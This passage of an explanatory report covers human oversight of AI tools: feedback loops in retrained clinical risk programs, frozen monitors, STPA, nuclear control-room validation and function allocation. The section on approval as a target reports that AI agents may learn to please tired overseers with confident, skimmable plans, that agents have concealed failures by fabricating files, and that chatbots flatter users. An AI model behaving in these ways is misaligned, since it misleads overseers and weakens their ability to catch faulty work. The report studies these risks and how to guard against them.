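Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In one experiment, a program predicted deaths after admission to intensive care and was set to catch 90 per cent of them. The researchers divided the records into ten periods, trained the program on one period and applied it to the next. They then changed some correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if the warnings had saved those patients. They retrained the program on the altered records and repeated the process.

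They measured the *AUC*, the chance that the program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, and *specificity*, the share of survivors the program leaves unflagged. When only 5 per cent of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining left the AUC at 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the program had no effect on care, and specificity at 27 per cent, compared with 44. Averaged over all the retrainings, specificity fell from 60 to 48 per cent when 5 per cent of correct warnings saved someone, and to 41 per cent when half did. The retrained programs also tended to underestimate risk, as in the invented ward.

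The large drop at the 5 per cent setting is surprising because so few records changed. Some of it may come from neglect rather than from successful treatment. The simulation also assumed that 1 per cent of the patients whom the program correctly judged safe would come to harm because staff neglected them. If a tenth of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, successful warnings change about five records at this setting and neglect changes about four.

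The loop can also damage a different program. In another experiment, Vaid and colleagues simulated a program that warned of acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new program to predict deaths. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new program's training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented the harm, 185 deaths disappeared from the data, and the new program's specificity fell from 63 to 54 per cent, a drop that locking the kidney program would not have prevented.

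These results come from simulations, but the first step of the loop happens in real hospitals. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, cite studies of TREWS, a sepsis alert system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner, and fewer patients died in hospital.

### When a wrong prediction comes true

A program may wrongly predict that a very ill patient will die. If the doctor believes the prediction, she may give the patient painkillers instead of treatment that could have saved him. He then dies, and the hospital's records make the prediction look correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when engineers retrain a program on such records.

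Under their starting conditions, about 10 per cent of patients died, and the program wrongly predicted death for 20 per cent of survivors. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die in any case, and the program would wrongly predict the deaths of 180 others. If doctors withheld treatment from those 180 patients and all of them died, the records would show 280 deaths. Anyone who compared the program's predictions with the records would find no false predictions of death.

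Adam and colleagues simulated this with records of 31,269 intensive-care stays. Whenever the program wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor followed it, the researchers changed the recorded outcome to death, then updated the program. When the doctors always followed the program, the false positive rate (the share of survivors it predicted would die) kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUC stayed stable. The AUC depends only on how the program ranks patients. That ranking can stay roughly the same while the program predicts death for more and more of them, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the problem.

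The false positive rate also depended on how engineers updated the program. It rose most when they adjusted the program slightly using only the newest batch of records, as a continuously learning tool might. Retraining on the past year's records alone was also among the worst methods, although earlier research had found it the best way to keep up with changes in a hospital's data. Keeping the original training data limited the rise, because the program had not influenced those records. In one comparison, a program trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated did better than one that engineers kept updating with the affected records.

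The false positive rate rose more slowly when doctors were sceptical and followed the program between 50 and 90 per cent of the time instead of always. In another version, doctors trusted the program less as its false positive rate on the original data increased. This helped with one type of program but not with another. The second type's false positive rate on the original data fell even as it performed worse for new patients, so doctors relying on that rate had no reason to trust the program less.

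Adam and colleagues analyzed a worst case, in which every false prediction that a doctor followed was fatal. But the loop can occur without such extreme consequences. They cite a study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which a program sent officers wherever police had already found the most crime. Officers find more crime where they patrol more, so a slight difference between two areas could eventually lead the program to send every patrol to one of them. Something similar could happen in Allegheny County if the child welfare program learned from estimates that workers had adjusted to match its own.

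### What the number means to the doctor

A doctor also learns from the tool, and what she learns depends on what she believes about the data it was trained on. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that predicts a cancer patient has two months to live. Aggressive treatment might extend his life if the program learned from patients who had received little treatment. But if those patients had received the heaviest treatment, such treatment would probably only add to his suffering.

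The researchers simulated a perfectly rational doctor who used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence. She chose between 10 and 20 units of a drug, and gave the higher dose if she expected it to add more than five months of life. When she was wrong only about how well the drug worked, the program's prediction corrected her belief and patients did better. But patients could do worse than if she had never seen the prediction when her only mistake was about how much of the drug earlier patients had received.

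The simulation used invented data and a single prediction, so it doesn't show what happens over repeated updates. But a feedback loop could easily produce the harmful kind of mistake. In the invented ward, the retrained program's 10 per cent figure is accurate for patients who receive early treatment. A doctor who mistakes this for the risk without treatment will stop treating them. A notice about the new version should therefore state how clinicians treated the patients in the training data, including whether they were responding to the old version's alerts.

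### When approval becomes the target

Developers often train AI systems on people's judgements of their output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this could create a feedback loop in *AI agents*, systems that carry out many steps and use other software with little human direction. An agent proposes a plan, and a person approves or rejects it. As she tires, she starts to approve plans because they sound fluent. If the developer counts her approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. She then has less to examine and approves plans even more readily.

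Suppose an agent proposes 100 plans, 10 of them faulty. With detailed explanations, the overseer rejects 8 faulty plans and mistakenly rejects 5 sound ones, so she approves 87. With short, confident summaries, she rejects only 1 faulty plan and 1 sound one, so she approves 98. The short summaries let through 9 faulty plans instead of 2, but a developer who trains the agent to maximise approvals will favour them, even if nobody wants the overseer to be less careful.

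Some steps in this argument are well supported. Experiments with older automation show that people often check reliable machines less. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which users preferred and trusted chatbots that flattered them. In a study of real conversations that they cite, users gave high ratings to exchanges that had distorted their beliefs. Other work has found that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by fabricating a file they could not find.

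The step that completes the loop is conjecture, because nobody has yet shown that approvals from tired overseers have made an agent harder to scrutinise. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential". An agent that conceals a failure may have learned to do so in some other way. They propose testing for the loop by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user shows signs of fatigue. They also note that developers increasingly use ratings from other AI systems instead of from people. That would weaken this loop, unless the AI raters had themselves learned from careless human approvals.

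### Learning from disagreement

Tools should sometimes learn from their operators. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that a clinician's decision to override a recommendation is among the most useful data a medical AI system can collect. In the studies they cite, clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of medication alerts. These overrides may contain knowledge that the system lacks, though designers usually treat them as failures.

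What a maker should learn from an override depends on the reason for it. Singh and colleagues distinguish five:

- *Context*: the clinician knows something that is not in the record, such as that the patient has stopped taking his medicine. The system needs better information about patients.
- *Judgement*: she has the same information and disagrees. Only these overrides directly count against the recommendation.
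- *Workflow*: she agrees but has no time to act that day. The maker should leave these out of the training data.
- *Protocol*: a clinic rule requires something else, so the system needs to know the rule.
- *Capability*: she lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the recommendation, so she needs support.

A tool that confuses these reasons can stop giving good advice. If 35 of 50 doctors reject a heart drug because they have never started a patient on it, a simple learning system will stop recommending the drug. The doctors would then never get the support they need to prescribe it.

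Acceptances can mislead too. Suppose 80 of a program's 100 recommendations are right. An experienced doctor accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones, or 76 right and 4 wrong. Her acceptance is useful evidence because 95 per cent of the recommendations she accepts are right. A colleague who accepts 95 per cent of everything accepts 76 right ones and 19 wrong ones. Only 80 per cent of those are right, the same share as in the full set, so his acceptance is no evidence that a recommendation is right.

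Singh and colleagues therefore give more weight to clinicians with more skill in the relevant area. They model the chance that a clinician prefers her own action a′ to the recommendation r as

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a′) − R(r)])

Here R is the true value of an action, and σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50 per cent. The weight β rises with the clinician's skill. When β is close to zero, her choice is nearly random, so it gives little information about which action is better. A low β doesn't describe the colleague who accepts nearly everything, because his choices are predictable rather than random.

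The proposal has other difficulties. Clinicians don't label their reasons, so the system has to infer them from patterns of behaviour. The researchers work for Altitude, a company that developed the approach in its own medical service, and they have not yet published tests of its predictions. They hope overrides will become rarer as the recommendations improve, but this would also happen if clinicians stopped thinking for themselves. Disagreement is a useful training signal only if the clinician is well informed and judges independently of the tool, and the override rate alone can't show whether either is true.

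### Keeping some evidence independent

The operator can help protect that independence by recording her own judgement before she sees the tool's advice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, and because it leaves a record that others can audit. The maker can also learn from a judgement that the tool's advice in that case did not influence. But years of using the tool may still have shaped her judgement. Recording it first also doesn't stop treatment from hiding risk, because the patient's outcome still depends on what she does next.

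To measure patients' risk without alerts, a hospital has to withhold the alerts for some of them. Feng and colleagues mention randomly choosing patients for whom staff receive no advice from the tool, where this is ethical. In the invented ward, the hospital could hide the alert for 20 of the 200 flagged patients. If nobody treated them early, about 8 would deteriorate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 8 out of 20 runs from about 19 to 64 per cent, so even this small group would be enough to show that the risk is above the 15 per cent threshold. But early treatment would have prevented 6 of those 8 cases. Unless the nurses noticed the danger themselves, the hospital would be allowing serious harm to keep its data accurate. Hiding alerts only for patients just above the threshold would be easier to justify, but the hospital would learn little about the sickest patients.

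It is safer to track which patients the alerts affected, and Vaid recommends that health systems do this promptly, according to Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* The maker can then exclude those patients from retraining or give the program a record that staff acted on a warning. In simulations by Vaid and colleagues, however, these corrections did not fully restore performance. Excluding the patients staff treated also removes many of the high-risk cases the program most needs to learn from.

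Adam and colleagues had more success with a similar remedy. When they dropped every new record in which the program had predicted death, the updated program performed almost as well as if they had removed only the false labels. But they kept the original training data, which contained many deaths. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the dataset.

### A monitor that does not learn

A tool that learns from its operators needs a separate check on whether it has learned the right thing. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) proposes a separate *frozen monitor* for programs that outline organs and tumours in scans. The monitor's settings stay fixed, its makers calibrate it on data that the learning program never uses, and it never learns from the correction that prompted an update. It controls an *update gate*, a test that each change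 must pass. If a change fails, the system returns to the previous version, which is called a *rollback*. The paper also proposes a protected set of reference cases on which performance must not fall by more than a fixed amount.

Zhu recommends reporting how often rollbacks happen, because a system that never rolls back either updates perfectly or has a broken monitor. The scheme also limits which corrections may affect other users. If several clinicians independently make the same kind of correction, it can enter the shared program. If only one clinician keeps making it, it affects only her own version, and a correction made only once stops applying when the case ends. This protects the program from one person's mistakes, but it delays learning from a specialist who knows something her colleagues don't. Clinicians who have all worked with the same program may also agree because using it has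 shaped their judgment in the same way. Nobody has tested this proposal yet.

Feng and colleagues give a statistical reason for keeping the monitor's data separate. Their method tracks patients who received only standard care, because extra treatment has not changed those patients' outcomes. If the tool's latest update also used those outcomes, the method's usual guarantees against false alarms no longer hold. Monitoring also depends on how people use the tool. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone whose predicted risk was above 50 per cent, which left few untreated high-risk patients to track. The monitor then took much longer to detect when the tool got worse mainly for high-risk patients.

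Frequent retraining delayed alarms as well, but this was not always bad. After a large change in the simulated patients, the typical alarm came 80 patients later than with a locked program. After a small change, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had already corrected the program. Feng and colleagues also used real surgical records from the COVID-19 pandemic to test a program that predicts nausea after operations. The monitor raised an alarm about the locked version, while a continually retrained version adapted and its risk estimates stayed accurate. Retraining can therefore work as its supporters hope, at least where it does not hide or distort the outcomes. A frozen monitor will also become outdated as patients change, so someone has to replace it periodically, using data collected independently of the tool.

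Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also addresses this problem in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use. Their makers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's future inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop. This wording fits false predictions that come true better than it fits the invented ward, where the original alerts were correct and acting on them caused the damage. The article leaves the choice of measures to the maker. Whatever the maker chooses, before the first retraining the hospital needs to start recording which patients it treated because of an alert, since it may be impossible to work this out from the records later.

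## How is human control designed in from the start?

Much of what operators need, such as a hospital's record of which treatments followed an alert, is easiest to set up before the system goes into use. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which presents an AI tool meant to help operators anticipate how leaked hydrogen will spread, points out that addressing safety early avoids expensive changes late in development. Late changes also tend to be less effective, because once a company has settled the software, displays and staffing, it can add little for the operator except a warning, a procedure or a training course.

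In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue that human control should guide every phase of analysis, design and evaluation. They separate *prior control*, which people exercise before a problem arises, from *realtime control*, which they exercise during it. Deciding in advance gives people time to think, but they know less about the situation than they would at the time, when it may be too late to act. Designers therefore have to settle what they can in advance and make sure the operator has enough time and information to decide the rest.

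### Constraints and tasks

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* gives two reasons why it is risky to start a design by watching people work and listing their tasks. First, the list covers only events that someone has observed. Edwin Hutchins, for example, recorded step by step how a crew worked out their ship's position, but when the gyrocompass failed, the crew organised the work quite differently. Second, the list describes work with the present equipment, and new equipment will change that work.

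*Cognitive work analysis*, a method developed by Jens Rasmussen, Kim Vicente and others, starts instead from constraints, meaning the purposes that people must serve and the limits they have to work within, whatever happens. The analyst begins with the purposes, resources and rules of the work and goes through five phases. An ambulance service can illustrate them:

1. *Work domain analysis* describes why the service exists and what limits it. It has to get suitable help to patients in time, with a certain number of crews and vehicles and a certain road network.
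2. *Activity analysis* describes what has to happen in situations that recur, such as judging how urgent a call is, without yet saying who does it.
3. *Strategies analysis* describes the different ways of doing it, including ways that are too laborious for people but practical for a machine.
4. *Social organisation and cooperation analysis* describes who could do each part. A dispatcher, a driver and a program may all be able to change a route.
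5. *Actor competencies analysis* describes what each person or machine would have to know and be able to do.

The analysis produces requirements for teams, training and displays. The analyst doesn't consider who could do the work until the fourth phase, so designers are less likely to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, as Bainbridge said they often did.

The paper describes a hypothetical program that assigns ambulances to two emergencies. It sends the nearest crew with first-aid training to a fractured leg and the nearest crew that can resuscitate to a heart attack. The dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack, so she sends both ambulances there, and the first crew can help until the second arrives. A designer working from the purpose of the service would have a reason to let her do this, while one working from the task "assign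 an ambulance to each incident" might build software that accepts only one per incident.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Cognitive work analysis shows what operators must remain able to do, but it identifies less directly which actions would cause harm. *System-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA, starts from the harm. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it because older methods focus mainly on component failures. Engineers using those methods divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the results.

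The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes several accidents that this approach would miss. In one, a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in a crosswind in 2012. The touchdown was too soft to activate the switches that detect weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft, would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft, and it hit a highway embankment.

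STPA treats such an accident as a failure of control. A *controller*, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller chooses its actions using a *process model*, its current picture of the process. VTT, a Finnish research centre, notes that a human controller's process model is a mental model. In the pilots' mental model the reversers were working, so more power made sense to them.

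A program can go wrong in the same way. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The vibration produced a false signal that the spacecraft had landed, so the software switched off the engines while it was still in the air, and it crashed.

When an analyst finds that an operator held a wrong belief, the analyst looks for the feedback that would have corrected it, rather than just telling the operator to be more careful. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator in which pilots kept breaking the brake pedals. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose that pilots feel when a real aircraft stops, so they pressed longer and harder than they needed to. The better solution was to change the software so that pilots could feel the stop, because stronger pedals or more training would not have removed the cause.

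### A threshold that moves overnight

The example of a hypothetical hospital illustrates the four steps of STPA. The hospital plans to buy a tool that estimates each patient's risk of deteriorating and raises an alert when that risk exceeds a threshold. Every night, software retrains the tool and resets the threshold to give the ward about 20 alerts a day. After a week with unusually sick patients, the threshold rises from 15 to 25 per cent. Four patients with a 20 per cent risk lose their alerts overnight, although their condition has not changed.

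**Step 1 is to identify losses and hazards.** The loss is that a patient dies or suffers harm that timely treatment would have prevented. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. In this case, the hazard is that a deteriorating patient goes more than 30 minutes without an assessment. The moving threshold is a possible cause of the hazard, so it does not belong in this step. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name particular causes this early tend to overlook others. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: staff must assess every deteriorating patient within 30 minutes.

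**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst draws the controllers, their actions and their feedback.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Assesses a patient; calls the emergency team | Vital signs, alerts, the patient's appearance |
| Retraining software | Changes the tool and its threshold | Patient records, number of alerts |
| Data team | Starts, stops or reverses retraining | Reports on the tool's accuracy |

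The table already shows a gap, because nothing tells the nurse what the threshold is.

In step 3, the analyst identifies **unsafe control actions** by considering four ways each control action could create a hazard. Thomas (2020), in an earlier *STPA Introduction*, lists them: the controller doesn't provide the action; provides it when it is harmful; provides it too early, too late or out of order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For the nurse, one unsafe control action is not assessing a deteriorating patient early.

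In step 4, the analyst develops loss scenarios to explain why a competent nurse might do this. Last week, the absence of an alert meant that a patient's risk was below 15 per cent, and she believes it still does. When an alert disappears overnight, she may take it as a sign that the patient is improving. She leaves the patient until the routine round four hours later. The tool, the retraining software and the nurse have all worked as intended, so a search for broken parts would find none.

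This scenario leads to a design requirement: *the retraining software must not put a new threshold into use until the nurse in charge has seen which current patients would lose their alerts and has accepted the change.* Anyone who later wants to remove the requirement can trace it through the scenario and the unsafe action to the loss it is meant to prevent.

The requirement also creates a new control action, accepting the change, which the analyst has to examine in the same way. After months of harmless changes, the nurse in charge may accept one without reviewing it. If the hospital does the analysis before it signs the contract, it may decide that a fixed threshold is better, an option it may not have after the purchase.

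### Testing the control room with real crews

An analysis on paper can still be wrong about what people will do. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore expects companies that want to build or modify a nuclear plant to test the finished design with operators. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) sets out twelve elements that its staff review. It is guidance and does not bind companies as regulations and licences do.

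Design begins with the plant's goals. The company divides these into functions, assigns each function to people or equipment, and breaks the functions assigned to people into tasks. From the tasks it works out which alarms, displays and controls operators need, then the jobs, procedures and training. It also studies earlier plants for problems. The company then checks whether each display and control supports a task and follows ergonomic guidelines, and records every mismatch as a discrepancy that it has to assess.

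The next step is *integrated system validation*, in which crews run the whole control room in a simulator. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) had set out a method and review criteria for such tests. Under the 2012 model, the people running the validation must never have worked on the design. The crews must be representative operators, such as licensed ones, and the company may not pick crews known for performing well or use people who took part in earlier evaluations. The simulator must match the plant, including the noise, the lighting and the delay before information appears.

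In the trial, crews face normal operations, equipment faults and accidents, sometimes with the minimum number of staff. The company decides beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes. Other measures, such as workload and situation awareness, may help explain a poor result. The trial must also check the assumptions about people in the plant's risk calculations. For example, if engineers have assumed that crews will diagnose a fault in time, the crews in the trial must show that they can.

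Modifications can require another trial if they change what operators do or how hard their work is. The NRC also asks companies replacing an old system to find out how operators used it, including in ways its designers didn't intend. This rule would be useful for hospitals too, because nurses may rely on an alert in ways its maker doesn't know about.

### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing also tested its assumptions about operators in a simulator when it developed the 737 MAX, but the tests left out much of what made the real situation difficult. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor on each flight, and false readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346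 people.

In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and counter it with the normal controls. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, they would follow an existing procedure and cut power to the motor that moved the tail surface. To check this, Boeing moved the tail surface in a simulator as MCAS would have and observed how pilots responded. Boeing did not simulate the sensor fault that could set off MCAS.

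The National Transportation Safety Board criticised this test in September 2019. A false reading from the sensor also set off a stall warning that shakes the control column, and it could bring up alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong with several alarms going off, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The board recommended that safety assessments consider the combined effect of all the alerts a fault can produce. The pilots' manuals had not explained MCAS before the first crash, so pilots had no mental model of it.

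Boeing had some warning that pilots might respond too slowly to unwanted MCAS activation. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the usual assumption of about four, and had judged the result catastrophic.

The Lion Air crew that flew the same aircraft the day before the crash recovered by switching off the electric trim, so the task was possible. But a safety assessment has to allow for crews who take longer, especially when the design produces confusing signals. There were other causes, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. Still, Boeing had made the safety of MCAS depend on pilots without first finding out whether they could do their part in the conditions the fault would create.

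### What guidelines for human-centred AI leave out

Most organisations that install an AI tool are more likely to use a list of principles than to carry out a nuclear-style validation. *Human-centred AI* is the usual name for efforts to design AI around people's needs and values. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) groups the advice from 18 selected papers on such guidelines under transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance (offering users several possible outputs), well-being and safety.

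He compared these with eight sociotechnical heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he and his colleagues had drawn from earlier research and checked against 306 problems in 13 real cases. The heuristics cover, for example, whether people can see how work is progressing and get feedback on it, whether they can vary how they do it, whether the benefit to them is worth the effort, and whether their skills match what the system requires.

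The two lists overlap a lot, but the AI guidelines focus on the tool and barely cover the organisation around it. To provide transparency, for example, a designer following the guidelines might add an explanation to each alert. Herrmann would also want a nurse who doesn't understand the explanation to be able to ask a data analyst or a specialist. A stop button is also not enough for human control, because stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous if some of the people involved don't know that it has stopped. He therefore prefers temporary interventions that people can easily reverse.

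The heuristics also treat change as normal. As people use and correct a tool, they change how they work and find reasons to redesign it, so a design that is suitable at first needs regular revision. Exercising control also takes effort, and someone has to plan for it. For example, the nurse in charge needs time to review new thresholds before approving them.

Xu and Gao also conclude that approaches to human-centred AI do not systematically consider the organisation, but they rely partly on work by Herrmann and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation. Only one of the 13 cases behind the heuristics involved AI. Herrmann acknowledges that the sociotechnical tradition has concentrated on the people who work in a system and paid too little attention to fairness for those outside it, such as someone whose benefit claim a program has flagged.

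### STPA on AI systems

Researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes that each AI in a system may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard, as the retraining software does in the hospital. *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, lists loss of fairness as a loss that analysts can start from. Starting from that loss could help them cover the outsiders whom the sociotechnical heuristics neglect.

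*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint that safeguards and oversight for the most advanced AI models must always match or exceed the deployed model's capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The equivalent in the hospital would be to keep the old threshold until the nurses know about the new one. A threshold is easy to read, but a developer may not know what a new model can do until after its release. The constraint requires the developer to find this out but doesn't specify a method.

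### Do the methods work?

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes of accidents that the others found, and many more, and cost much less. They report that in some cases the analysts had not been told about an accident that had already happened, and only STPA found its cause. These blind tests are the most persuasive evidence, but the claims come from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Finding more possible causes also does not necessarily make a system safer.

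Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This estimate calls for some caution because Thomas co-wrote the published account, and because it is easier to see what would have prevented an incident after it has happened. But if it is even roughly right, the analysis took little work compared with the incidents it could have prevented.

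The evidence for cognitive work analysis comes mainly from studies of displays. Vicente's 2002 review found that people performed better with *ecological interfaces*, which show operators the constraints of the process, than with conventional ones. Engineers have also used parts of the method to design teams for military aircraft. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* acknowledges that nobody has yet demonstrated the method on the kind of flexible human-AI system the paper recommends.

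Validation trials measure performance directly, but they test a particular design and usually involve few crews. With so few crews, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. If one crew in ten would make a dangerous mistake in a new control room, the chance that eight crews would all get through one trial without making it is 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent.

None of these studies shows that projects using the methods have fewer accidents. Supporters can fairly reply that comparing accident rates would be almost impossible. If 2 per cent of projects led to a serious accident and a method halved that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 projects in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A more practical test would give independent teams designs containing flaws known only to the researchers, and count how many the teams find with each method.

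A more immediate objection is the effort these methods take. With ten controllers that each have five control actions, and four ways each action can be unsafe, an STPA analyst has 200 combinations to consider before writing any loss scenarios. Cognitive work analysis also takes considerable effort for large systems. Analysts can reduce the effort of STPA by starting with the worst losses or handing over some of the paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes that language models take over repetitive parts of the analysis.

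Using AI for safety analysis brings back the problem of supervising a machine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis and identified hazards such as a report being emailed with unresolved errors, and results coming from different versions of a model without anyone realising.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, proposes a formal structure for loss scenarios to keep newcomers from getting stuck and help reviewers find gaps. This should help reviewers notice a missing scenario, but they can't use it to check whether the analyst has understood how nurses use an alert, so the analyst needs to involve nurses.

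Analysts cannot foresee everything. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (2022) questions whether a method derived from Leveson's work for the earliest stage of design would cope with novel situations, because it seems to assume that designers can specify the goals and safe actions in advance. For unforeseen events, the paper favours designs based on cognitive work analysis, which let operators adapt what they do within fixed limits. Designers can combine STPA, which they can use to block the dangerous actions that analysts identify, with cognitive work analysis, which leaves operators room to deal with the rest. Some problems will still appear only in use, so the last of the NRC's twelve elements is to monitor how people perform once the plant is running.

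## How should work and final authority be divided?

Under any design method, someone has to decide which parts of the work go to people, which go to machines, and whose decision stands when they disagree. Engineers call this *function allocation*. The best-known early guide to it is a list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited.

According to Fitts's list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, remembering a great deal for a long time, generalising from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. The designer gave each job to whichever side was better at it.

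Some entries in the list are out of date, since computers now remember far more than people and match them at recognising many kinds of image. But updating the entries would not fix the method. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* objects that the list compares fixed abilities, whereas what a person or machine can do depends on the circumstances. An ambulance program may choose better routes than a driver on most days but worse ones when a flood closes half the roads. The list also encourages designers to assign each job to either a person or a machine, so they may overlook work that the two could do together or pass back and forth.

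### Ten levels and four stages

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels. Researchers usually quote it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
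| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is the important one for final authority because it reverses what happens when the operator doesn't respond. If a distracted operator fails to answer 10 requests out of 100, a level 5 system leaves those 10 actions undone, while a level 6 system carries them out unchecked. Designers choosing between the two should therefore ask whether it is safer to do nothing or to go ahead. Waiting for approval is usually safer for a program that stops patients' medicines, but it could be disastrous for one that shuts down an overheating reactor.

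Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens pointed out in 2000 that a machine can automate some parts of a job more than others. They divided the job into four stages, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A hospital ward's alert program, for example, does nearly all the gathering and analysis of vital signs but leaves staff to choose the treatment and give it. They advised designers to pick a level of automation for each stage and check how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness, vigilance and skill, then consider how reliable the machine was and how serious its errors would be. The disputed lumberjack effect, the idea that people cope worse with a failure when more of the job was automated, grew out of the same way of ranking automation.

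### Automation changes the job it takes over

Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in 2002 that these schemes all wrongly treat work as a fixed set of tasks, some of which a machine can take over without changing the rest. The machine changes the remaining tasks and creates new ones, such as setting it up, interpreting it and watching it. The result is the leftover job that Bainbridge described.

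The fixed picture can be misleading. Suppose staff at a claims office handle 60 claims a day. Of these, 45 are simple and take 5 minutes each, and 15 are hard and take 17 minutes each, for a total of 480 minutes and an average of 8. A manager hands the simple claims to a tool and, using the average, expects to save 45 × 8 = 360 minutes, leaving 120 minutes of staff work. But the simple claims took only 225 minutes, so staff still need 255 minutes for the hard ones, more than twice what the manager planned for, plus any time spent checking the tool. Staff also now handle only hard claims, and gradually lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like.

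This objection is a little unfair to the four-stage model, since designers using it are supposed to consider the effects on people. But the model offers little guidance on how the person and the machine should coordinate once the designer has picked the levels of automation, which is the problem Dekker and Woods thought designers should be working on.

### Who needs whom

*Coactive design*, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, starts from the coordination between people and machines. Its main tool is an interdependence table, in which the designer breaks a task into parts and records whether each participant could do each part alone and whether the other could help. Johnson and colleagues colour the answers from green to red, depending on how reliably a participant can do the part and how much help that participant needs.

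Suppose the hospital telemedicine robot from the earlier example finds its corridor blocked. A nurse can see through its camera from the ward desk. The ratings in this example are invented.

| Part of the task | Robot does it | Nurse helps the robot | Nurse does it | Robot helps the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the blockage | Can, but misses low cables | More reliable | Can, but the camera has blind spots | More reliable |
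| Judge how long it will last | Needs help | Essential | Can | No help |
| Choose another route | Can | No help | Can, but may not know which lifts work | More reliable |
| Drive the new route | Can | No help | Cannot, because the video lags | – |

The robot cannot do the whole task alone because it gets stuck at the second row. It can't tell a parked trolley from an emergency that will be over in a minute. The nurse cannot do it alone either, because she gets stuck at the fourth. The two have to depend on each other, and the design has to support that in three ways:

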